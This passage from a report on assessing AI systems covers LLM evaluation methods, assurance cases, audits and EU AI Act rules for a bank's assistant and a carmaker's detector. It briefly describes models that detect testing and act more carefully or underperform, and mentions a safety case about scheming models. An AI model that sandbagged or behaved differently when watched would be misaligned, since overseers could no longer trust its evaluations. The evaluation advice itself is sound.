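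The supplier can document the model, publish general test results and train the model to avoid harmful answers. The bank has to do any work that depends on how the model is used. Mock and colleagues warn that a model that summarises general texts well may do worse on legal texts or tenders, where even a person needs special knowledge to see what matters.

They also suggest combining the metrics into a weighted sum. This is a reasonable way to choose between models that meet every target, but it can hide a serious fault, as the averages in VDE SPEC can. The bank should therefore check each target separately first.

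### Scoring an open-ended answer

If a customer asks whether early repayment costs anything, the assistant can give a correct answer in many different wordings. The bank has several ways to score it:

| Method | What the bank counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Closeness to an answer that an expert wrote | A single wrong word, such as "no fee" for "a fee" |
| Human rating | Answers that loan officers accept | Confident mistakes that the officers overlook |
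| Model as judge | Answers that another model accepts | Mistakes that the judge would make too |
| Task success | Tasks that end in the right result | Harmful steps along the way |
| Repeated trials | Questions that the assistant answers correctly every time | Kinds of question missing from the test |

Reference answers work well for short facts, such as the amount of a fee. For longer answers, a list of points to check is better than a full reference answer. For example, the answer might have to state the fee and the notice period and not promise a refund. People or a model can then check each point. For critical uses, Mock and colleagues still consider human evaluation necessary, although it takes time.

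A model can judge thousands of answers overnight, but its mistakes distort the result. Suppose the assistant answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 99% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge then reports 93.1%. If experts grade a sample to estimate these two acceptance rates, *a* and *b*, the bank can correct the figure:

true share = (reported share − *b*) / (*a* − *b*) = (0.931 − 0.40) / (0.99 − 0.40) = 0.90.

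The sample needs enough wrong answers to estimate *b*. Among 200 random answers there would be only about 20.

Asking a judge to assess the same evidence twice is a weak check of its reliability. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had models rate the engineering of 30 public agent projects from their code and documentation. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 projects got the same result, but when the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. Naik and colleagues also cite research in which judges comparing two answers often changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed, so the bank should run such comparisons in both orders.

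The bank can check an agent's final result, such as whether the payment date in the database is correct, but that check passes even if the agent opened another customer's file on the way. People may also reject work that passes an automated test. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a review of 296 AI-written code changes in which the software maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated test scores.

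The bank therefore needs criteria for how the agent works as well as for its results. AgentStripes lists 40 capabilities to check, such as whether a run has to stop eventually and whether somebody approves important actions. It rates the evidence for each capability separately on a scale of seven "stripes", and documents and code alone can earn at most two. Naik and colleagues have not yet validated these levels, but the list is a useful starting point for an assessor.

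Logs also need checking, because a log may record that the agent moved a payment date without recording who authorised the change. Solozobov found that treating the existence of a log as sufficient evidence gave too favourable a result in 75% of 64 synthetic cases.

### Right once or right every time

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the number of tries affects the result. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four similar ones. Each model answered every question six times. Five of the models show how much depends on the metric:

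| Model | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in four tries | Correct in all four tries | Correct in all 16 tries on a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 97.8% | 93.7% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

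GPT-6.2 Sol is ahead if one success in four is enough, and GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead if every try counts. The last two columns also reverse the order of Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol. The five best models in the study scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% over 16 tries.

Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance of four correct answers from the six they collected. If *c* of the six are correct, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all correct is

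C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items from *n*. With five correct answers out of six, this gives 5/15, or 33%, although the accuracy on one try is 83%. For a group, they multiplied the results for its four questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would answer about 70% correctly on all 16 tries. The actual share was 92.4% because its errors fall on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from answers that varied between tries. The bank can find a constant mistake by testing once and then correct its instructions, but it can easily miss a mistake that appears in one answer out of six.

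Accuracy on one try is a better measure for a customer who asks once, so the 86% doesn't mean that 14% of customers would get a wrong answer. The stricter metric suits a process that depends on many correct answers in a row, or a bank that wants two customers with the same question to get the same answer.

The benchmark probably also exaggerates the problem for ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individuals also made mistakes. They were right 90.8% of the time on one question from each group, and nobody tested whether they would be right repeatedly.

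In the study, Gemini 4 Carbon's score over 16 tries fell from 80.5% to 63.1% at a setting that made it reason less, so a bank that changes this setting to save money has to test again. The study also used one model to judge the answers and a second to review those the judge rejected, and the second flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. That review could not find wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

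### When nobody knows the right answer

Some tasks have no answer key at all. Lee and colleagues sort the parts of an assurance case into types that help with such tasks. For the bank's assistant, their three types of claim might be:

- assertion-based: the assistant is at least as accurate as the bank's telephone staff
- constrained: it is accurate for written questions about consumer loans
- capability-limited: it cannot change an account

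The evidence needed for the last claim depends on why it is true. If the assistant has no connection to the account system, an engineer can check that by inspecting the system. If the assistant only refuses when asked, the bank has to test many ways of asking.

Their arguments can be demonstrative (the safeguards together meet the requirements), comparative, risk-based, causal (the developer found and removed the cause of a fault), capability-oriented or normative (the system follows a recognised standard). The evidence falls into seven groups: tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proof, data from operation, and analysis of the model's inner workings. The types overlap, so they are more useful as a list of options than as a strict classification.

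Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 publications and found that comparative claims often included a named baseline but no information about how well it had been checked. At most a tenth of the publications linked their claims to monitoring in operation.

They then give four patterns for recurring problems: risks that appear only in testing, a lack of known correct answers, systems that keep changing, and several competing thresholds. They applied the second pattern to a government pilot. Two officials normally score each tender separately and then settle their differences. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them, with the tender and the scoring rules in its prompt. There is no list of correct scores, so they claimed only that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

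On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two people and 2.8% between a person and the model. Both averages were below the 5% limit, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the new process.

The numbers do not support such a firm conclusion. Lee and colleagues use the same symbol for the difference between the processes (−0.2 points) and for the new process's inconsistency rate (2.8%), and they compare the rate with the limit. Showing that the new process is no worse than the old one requires a limit on the difference. Under their test, a new process with 4.9% inconsistency could pass even though the old one had 3.0%.

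The sample is also small. If each tender counts once and the two results are independent, the new process could still be about 2.6 points worse at the 95% confidence level. If the two processes are equally consistent, the government would need about 3,600 tenders to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one is at most one point worse.

The official and the model may also agree on a wrong answer because both favour polished writing. Planting known faults in the synthetic tenders, such as a bid that breaks a mandatory rule, would partly remedy this, as it does when testing reviewers of assurance cases.

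### When the supplier changes the model

The carmaker decides when to install a new version of its detector, but the bank may have no such control because, as Lee and colleagues point out, its supplier can change the model without notice. Mock and colleagues add that an application may depend on other outside systems, such as a search engine, whose future behaviour nobody can guarantee at launch.

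In the safety case pattern for systems that change, the owner shows after each update that it followed its change procedure, that the new version does no worse than the previous one on safety tests, and that the new version's performance indicators stay within limits set beforehand. The owner also records who approved the updated safety case.

The comparison with the previous version is the weakest part. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the last, six updates can take the assistant from 97% to 91% without any of them failing the comparison. The limits therefore have to stay fixed, and the bank should also compare each version with the first one it approved.

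An updated assistant can get the same test score as the old version while making different mistakes. Suppose both versions of a bank's assistant answer 485 of 500 test questions correctly, but the new one corrects the 15 old mistakes and makes 15 new ones. If the old mistakes concerned opening hours and the new ones concern the right to cancel a loan, the update has made the assistant worse. The bank should therefore compare the versions question by question.

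If the supplier allows it, the bank can stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one. It can also ask the assistant the same 100 questions every night to detect unannounced changes. One new mistake may be chance, but ten in one night are a reason to investigate. The bank also needs a plan for when the supplier withdraws the version the bank approved, such as sending customers back to the telephone staff.

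### Tests that the model has seen or can recognise

A test is *contaminated* if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. Suppose a model saw a fifth of the questions in training and gets all of those right, but gets only 80% of the others right. It scores 84%, but the extra four points are no evidence of how well it will handle new customers' questions. The bank usually can't check for contamination, because suppliers seldom give access to their training data.

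A bank can write new questions from its own documents and keep them private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and held back the other 432. Even private questions reach the supplier when the bank sends them to the supplier's model, so the contract should forbid the supplier to train on them.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Test questions often look artificial, with tidy wording and invented names. A model that detects this might be more careful than it is with customers, or might perform below its full ability. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those as tests too.

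The bank can make its tests more realistic by using past customer questions, with the personal data removed. It can also have loan officers grade a sample of answers from everyday use. If they find errors in 3% of test answers and 6% of everyday ones, the test is too favourable, although a different mix of questions could also explain the difference. Matching error rates would be reassuring for common questions but would provide little evidence about rare situations, so an assessor should list that uncertainty among the residual risks.

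### Safety cases from model developers

The companies that train the most capable models have begun to use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has written outlines and templates for them. These cases often deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

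Several rely on an *inability argument*, which claims that the model cannot do enough to cause the harm. It usually goes as follows:

1. Describe the harm, for example an unskilled person breaking into a power company's network.
2. List the abilities that this would require.
3. Build test tasks that stand for those abilities, preferably easier than the real ones.
4. Give the model good tools and instructions, and let it try many times.
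5. If it fails the easier tasks, conclude that it would fail the real ones.

The argument does not depend on the model's intentions or on filters that somebody might get around, but each step can fail. The list may omit another route to the harm, or the tasks may test the wrong skill. An attacker may be better than the testers at getting results out of the model, and somebody may later connect it to better tools.

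The number of tries also matters, as it did for the sticker attack on the detector. After 100 independent failures, the model's true success rate could still be about 3%, which would probably be enough for an attacker who can make another 100 attempts.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests generally cannot rule out a particular harmful capability, and that a model could behave worse than anything testers have found. It also reports that leading models already outperform experts with doctorates at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. If a model can do something harmful, its developer cannot argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability, and has to argue instead that the safeguards are adequate.

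Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that developers argue a model is safe to release because they found no problem at the end of development, whereas a traditional safety case covers the whole life of a system. Aircraft engineers, for example, rely on design decisions that reduce danger as well as on test flights without a crash. A model developer could similarly explain how it chose training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons.

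An assurance case relies heavily on late tests because many of a model's abilities appear only after training, but it should still cover earlier decisions.

Customers get little direct help from these documents. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot maker that wants a coding agent to write software for its products. The company could use a safety case for the model as part of its own argument. In the exercise, they use a Google DeepMind case about *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its users' aims. However, they report that developers do not currently make such component cases available to customers.

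Barrett and colleagues also warn that a polished document no longer proves that anyone understands the system, since AI can now write one. They propose testing whether the person who approves a system can explain the argument, predict what would happen in new situations and say what would change the decision. They have designed the tests but not yet tried them on anyone.

Even an excellent assurance case from the supplier would cover only part of what the bank needs, because evidence that a model cannot help someone build a weapon does not show that it will quote the correct fee. The bank should ask the supplier for the model's known weaknesses, test results in the languages the bank's customers use, and advance notice of updates.

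## Outside checks, legal standing and reassessment

The bank and the carmaker could carry out every step described so far by themselves. Applicants, customers and authorities then have to decide how much they can rely on the result, and for how long.

### Who checks, and how closely

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself; in a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party examines it; and in a third-party audit, an independent body does. Under the draft standard reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an audit still counts as internal if an outside firm carries it out on the organisation's behalf, so hiring a consultant does not make an assessment independent. For example, in *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), VDE offers to guide companies through a MISSION KI assessment and document the results jointly with them. This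 help is useful, but the resulting report is closer to a self-assessment than to an independent assessment.

The depth of the check matters as much as the assessor's independence:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Faults that only insiders know about | Faults that the team would rather not see |
| Outside review of the documents | Missing hazards, unsuitable metrics, gaps in the argument | Wrong labels, omitted records, tests that the developer never reported |
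| Outside tests | Errors in the developer's figures, weaknesses that the developer did not look for | Rare failures, and conditions missing from the assessor's own data |

The bank's internal auditors, who can see every loan, may learn more than an outsider who receives only a tidy file. An outsider can narrow this difference cheaply by checking a sample. Suppose 2% of the records in the bank's test are wrong. If the assessor compares 150 randomly chosen records with the original payments, the chance of finding at least one error is

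1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

The assessor should draw the sample from the bank's lending system, because the bank may have left some applications out of the test file.

Most assessors could not repeat the carmaker's three million kilometres of driving, but they could stage a few hundred difficult encounters of their own choice on a test track and check that the carmaker's recordings are complete.

### Trials of the two German catalogues

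Fraunhofer IAIS has continued its work in the Certified AI project. One of the project's white papers, *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026), describes how to build parts of the catalogue into everyday development. Teams write an AI profile, describe their data in a datasheet, record important decisions and keep a list of metrics. BITMARCK, an IT company that serves German health insurers, introduced the method in its own projects, and one of the paper's eight authors works there. The case is evidence that a company can fit the catalogue into its ordinary work, but it does not test whether two independent assessors would reach the same verdict.

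Little public data exists on cost, time or agreement between assessors for either catalogue. The earlier assessment of the emotion recogniser could not measure agreement because the system's builders were its only assessors. According to idw, a German science news service, MISSION KI planned to test assessment methods on real applications in Kaiserslautern, but the OECD entry on the standard lists no use cases yet.

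Agreement would need careful measurement, because a high percentage can mean little. Fink and colleagues count more than 200 criteria in the Fraunhofer catalogue, and a decent application will meet most of them. Suppose two assessors each judge 100 criteria. Both accept 85, both reject 3, and they disagree on 12, with each assessor rejecting 6 that the other accepts. They agree on 88%. But since each accepts 91 criteria, they would agree on about 83.6% by chance, so the agreement beyond chance is only

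(0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27,

on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each assessor rejected nine criteria, and only three of these were the same. A buyer who wants to know how reliable an assessment is could pay two teams to assess one dimension separately and compare the criteria they reject.

### What a seal covers

Know Center, a research company in Graz, awards a voluntary seal under a guideline that took effect on 1 April 2026. According to Know Center's *Trustworthy AI*, an applicant must have Know Center assess the system during research or while it is a prototype. The applicant must then monitor the system at regular intervals, confirm to Know Center that it is doing so, and keep the records for five years. The seal is valid for 24 months. Know Center can revoke it or refuse to renew it, and nobody has a legal right to receive one.

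An outside assessment of the prototype is better than none, and early criticism is easy to act on. However, the guideline sets no metrics or target values, and the product that customers use may differ from the prototype. The bank retrains its model once a year, so within 24 months the seal would apply to models that Know Center had never assessed. The criteria also include economic viability and research by a European company, which may matter to a buyer but do not affect how often the system refuses reliable borrowers.

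### Verification organisations and their customers

American lawmakers are working on a more formal arrangement, the *independent verification organisation*. This is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list the main laws so far:

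- California created an official designation for such organisations in September 2026, but does not require anyone to use them
- Connecticut set up a pilot in May 2026 with up to five organisations
- Illinois will require large developers of the most capable models to undergo yearly outside audits for catastrophic risks from 2028

Kalkar and colleagues object that lawmakers have designed most of these arrangements around catastrophic risks from the most capable models. They want verification to cover ordinary applications too, where the need depends on the use. For example, the same model might need an outside check if it screens job applicants but not if it drafts emails. This fits the Fraunhofer view that only an application in its context can be trustworthy. Some of the authors work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, so they have an interest in a wider market for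 it.

Kalkar and colleagues' most important concern is money. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to please the developer. If the developer only permits an evaluation, it can still restrict what the evaluator publishes. They also cite reports of developers that gave evaluators little access or very little time. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. This should help with access, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication have already begun.

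A developer can exploit the choice of assessor even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each of three assessors has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a faulty system. If the developer can hire all three and publish only the best report, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%. A public register in which assessors enter each assignment before they start would expose this practice. Kalkar and colleagues discuss another remedy, a fund that separates the companies that pay from the organisations that evaluate.

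### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Those most relevant to an assessment are:

- Risk management: the provider identifies and reduces foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The remaining risk must be acceptable, and tests must use metrics and thresholds that the provider defined beforehand.
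- Documentation: the provider completes a technical file before release, keeps it up to date and shows it to the authorities on request.
- Accuracy: the system reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its instructions state the accuracy and the metrics.
- Conformity assessment: somebody checks before release that the system meets the requirements.

The Act gives no number for "appropriate", so a provider still has to justify its own targets. The last requirement is weaker than it sounds, because many providers may carry out the check themselves:

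| System | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals, and most other uses listed in Annex III of the Act | The provider |
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards; otherwise a *notified body*, an independent assessor approved by a member state |
| Safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever checks the product under its own EU law, often a notified body |
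| Safety components of cars | The vehicle approval authorities, under separate rules |

The bank is the provider because it built the system for its own use, so no outsider has to check the system before release. The carmaker's detector is largely outside the Act's procedure because EU vehicle law is in Section B of the Act's Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes how Section B affects machinery, which lawmakers recently moved there. The full set of high-risk rules does not apply directly to machinery, and the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law instead.

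### Later dates and late standards

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For the uses in Annex III, including credit assessment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

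The main reason was a shortage of *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*). The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), also cites delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This *presumption of conformity* begins only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

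EN 18286, a standard for high-risk systems, sets out how a provider should organise its quality management. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development as of October. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Her request matters because the standards will fill in much of what the Act leaves open, such as how to test accuracy.

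EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which deals with quality management (BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026)). Following the standard in full therefore gives a company no presumption that its system is accurate. The standard is also less useful to the bank than to a software company, because banks can meet most of Article 17 through the governance rules they already follow under financial law.

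### What a catalogue result proves in law

Neither the Fraunhofer catalogue nor the MISSION KI standard is a harmonised standard, so a good result under either creates no presumption of conformity, and neither does a seal. A system can pass a Fraunhofer assessment and still break the Act, for instance if the bank left a required item out of its technical file. A lawful system can also fail the assessment if the bank set a stricter target than the law requires.

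The file is still useful as evidence. The bank can put its risk analysis, its reasons for the metrics and its test reports into the technical file that the Act requires. If the records are reliably dated, they also show that the bank defined its thresholds beforehand. An authority or a court can examine this evidence and reach its own conclusion.

VDE lists lower liability risk among the benefits of a MISSION KI assessment. This is plausible where a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. But the file can also count against the company. If the bank recorded a 12-point gap between groups in March and was still using the model in December, a refused applicant's lawyer could use the file to prove that the bank knew about the gap.

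For systems below the high-risk threshold, the Act imposes at most transparency duties, as VDE (2025) points out, so a voluntary assessment mainly helps to persuade customers. The provider's declared purpose determines some of these classifications. Under the amended Act, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This covers software that stops lift doors from closing on somebody, but not software that shortens the wait for a lift. An assessor should check that the declared purpose matches what the system does.

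### Changes in the world and changes in the model

An assessment can become outdated because of changes in the model or in the world. The bank can tell these apart by storing 500 old applications and scoring them again every month. If any result differs, the model, its rules or the software around them have changed. If all 500 results stay the same but approvals in daily use change, the cause is in the new applications or in the data that reach the system.

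The Fraunhofer catalogue covers both kinds of change under control of dynamics. The bank might apply these requirements as follows:

| Dimension | What could change | What the bank checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A new law forbids using age | The gaps between groups, and whether each justified difference is still lawful |
| Transparency | The bank adds inputs that applicants do not recognise | Whether refused applicants still understand their letters |
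| Reliability | Interest rates rise and more borrowers default | Predicted defaults against actual ones |
| Safety and security | Fraudsters learn to forge payslips | Whether the existing safeguards still catch forgeries |
| Data protection | A leak elsewhere makes anonymous records identifiable | Whether somebody could now identify borrowers in the training data |

For each of these areas, the developer has to justify how often it checks and say what it will do if a check fails. No such area covers autonomy and control. This is a gap, because loan officers may gradually stop reading the files and just confirm what the system suggests. The bank can watch for this by tracking how often officers overturn the system's refusals.

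### When a result expires

According to the OECD, three events make a MISSION KI result invalid:

- the intended purpose changes
- conditions outside the system change materially, for example through drift
- the developer significantly modifies the system

A developer always knows about the first and third events. The second can happen without anyone noticing, so a company that does not monitor its system could keep showing customers an invalid report in good faith. A fixed expiry date, such as Know Center's 24 months, limits how long this can last, but it does not reveal a change in the second month. A result should therefore have both an expiry date and a list of events that invalidate it sooner.

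Kalkar and colleagues would also restrict a result to the customers, workflow and country that the evaluators considered. If the bank opened branches in Austria, it could not assume that a result for German applicants still held.

Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the intended purpose. The bank can therefore describe its yearly retraining in the original file, along with the tests each new model must pass. If it adds social media posts as an input, it will probably need a new assessment.

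### Keeping the assurance case up to date

An assurance case can also change while the system is in use. The developer links claims and assumptions to measurements taken during operation and sets a limit for each measurement. UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, calls such a measurement a *safety performance indicator*. If a measurement crosses its limit, the claim that depends on it no longer has support, and somebody has to decide whether to correct the system, restrict its use or revise the argument.

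It is best to monitor assumptions as well as failures, because a false assumption can usually be detected earlier. Suppose rain or a dirty lens affects one encounter in ten instead of the assumed one in 20, so that the carmaker's main claim no longer follows. In the first 1,000 encounters, the fleet would probably record no late reports, but it would record about 100 encounters with rain or a dirty lens instead of the expected 50, far more than chance could explain. The carmaker would know after about 100,000 kilometres that its argument had failed, before the fault had injured anybody.

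Software can recalculate confidence in each claim during operation, as in the experiment with the traffic cone detector. For most companies, a simple alarm that names the affected claim and the person responsible is enough. But the alarm depends on the quality of the data. A camera that misses a pedestrian does not record the miss, so the carmaker also has to look for sudden braking, radar detections without a matching camera detection, and complaints.

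### A fall in approvals after release

Suppose the bank releases the system from the earlier fairness example, which approves 76% of applicants in group A and 62% in group B. About 900 people from each group apply per quarter. In the third quarter, group A's approval rate is still 76%, but group B's has fallen to 55%.

With 900 applicants, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than about three points, so a fall of seven points needs an explanation. The bank promised to review the model's inputs if the ratio of the two approval rates fell below 0.8, and the ratio is now 0.72. The bank can check this ratio immediately, but it will not know for a year who has repaid.

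It first scores its 500 stored applications again and gets the same results as before, so the model and its rules have not changed. Two explanations fit the new figures equally well:

| | Before | Fewer people in group B can repay | A data source has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group B who would repay | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Approval rate among them | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Approval rate among the others | 20% | 20% | 20% |
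| Overall approval rate | 62% | 55% | 55% |

In the first case, which could arise if a large employer closed, the system works as it did in the test and still satisfies equalised odds. In the second case, it treats reliable borrowers in group B worse than those in group A, and the 12-point gap is far above the bank's limit of five. Repayment records will be of little help in telling the two cases apart, because after a year about 82% of the quarter's borrowers in group B will have repaid in the first case and about 85% in the second, a difference that chance could easily hide.

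The bank therefore compares the inputs with those in the original test. Incomes and debts have hardly changed. But on 3 July the credit bureau began to count mobile phone contracts as debts, and far more people in group B have such contracts in their records. When the bank removes these entries and rescores the quarter's applications, group B's approval rate rises to 61%, which strongly supports the second explanation.

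About 63 reliable borrowers in group B no longer get loans because of the change. Overall accuracy is still about 83.5%, above the bank's target of 80%, so a monitor that tracked only accuracy would not have raised an alarm.

The bank should then:

1. suspend automatic refusals for applicants with the new entries and have loan officers decide these cases
2. correct the input and repeat the fairness and accuracy tests before switching automatic refusals back on
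3. contact the people it refused since 3 July and offer them a new decision
4. mark the fairness result as invalid from 3 July until the new tests are complete, and update the assurance case

Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank may also have to report the fault to the authorities, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The quarterly check found the fault almost three months after it began. The bank could have found it within days by comparing each input with its usual range, which requires neither repayment records nor information about anyone's group. It should add this daily check to the file and record the unwritten assumption that failed, which was that the credit bureau would keep counting debts in the same way.
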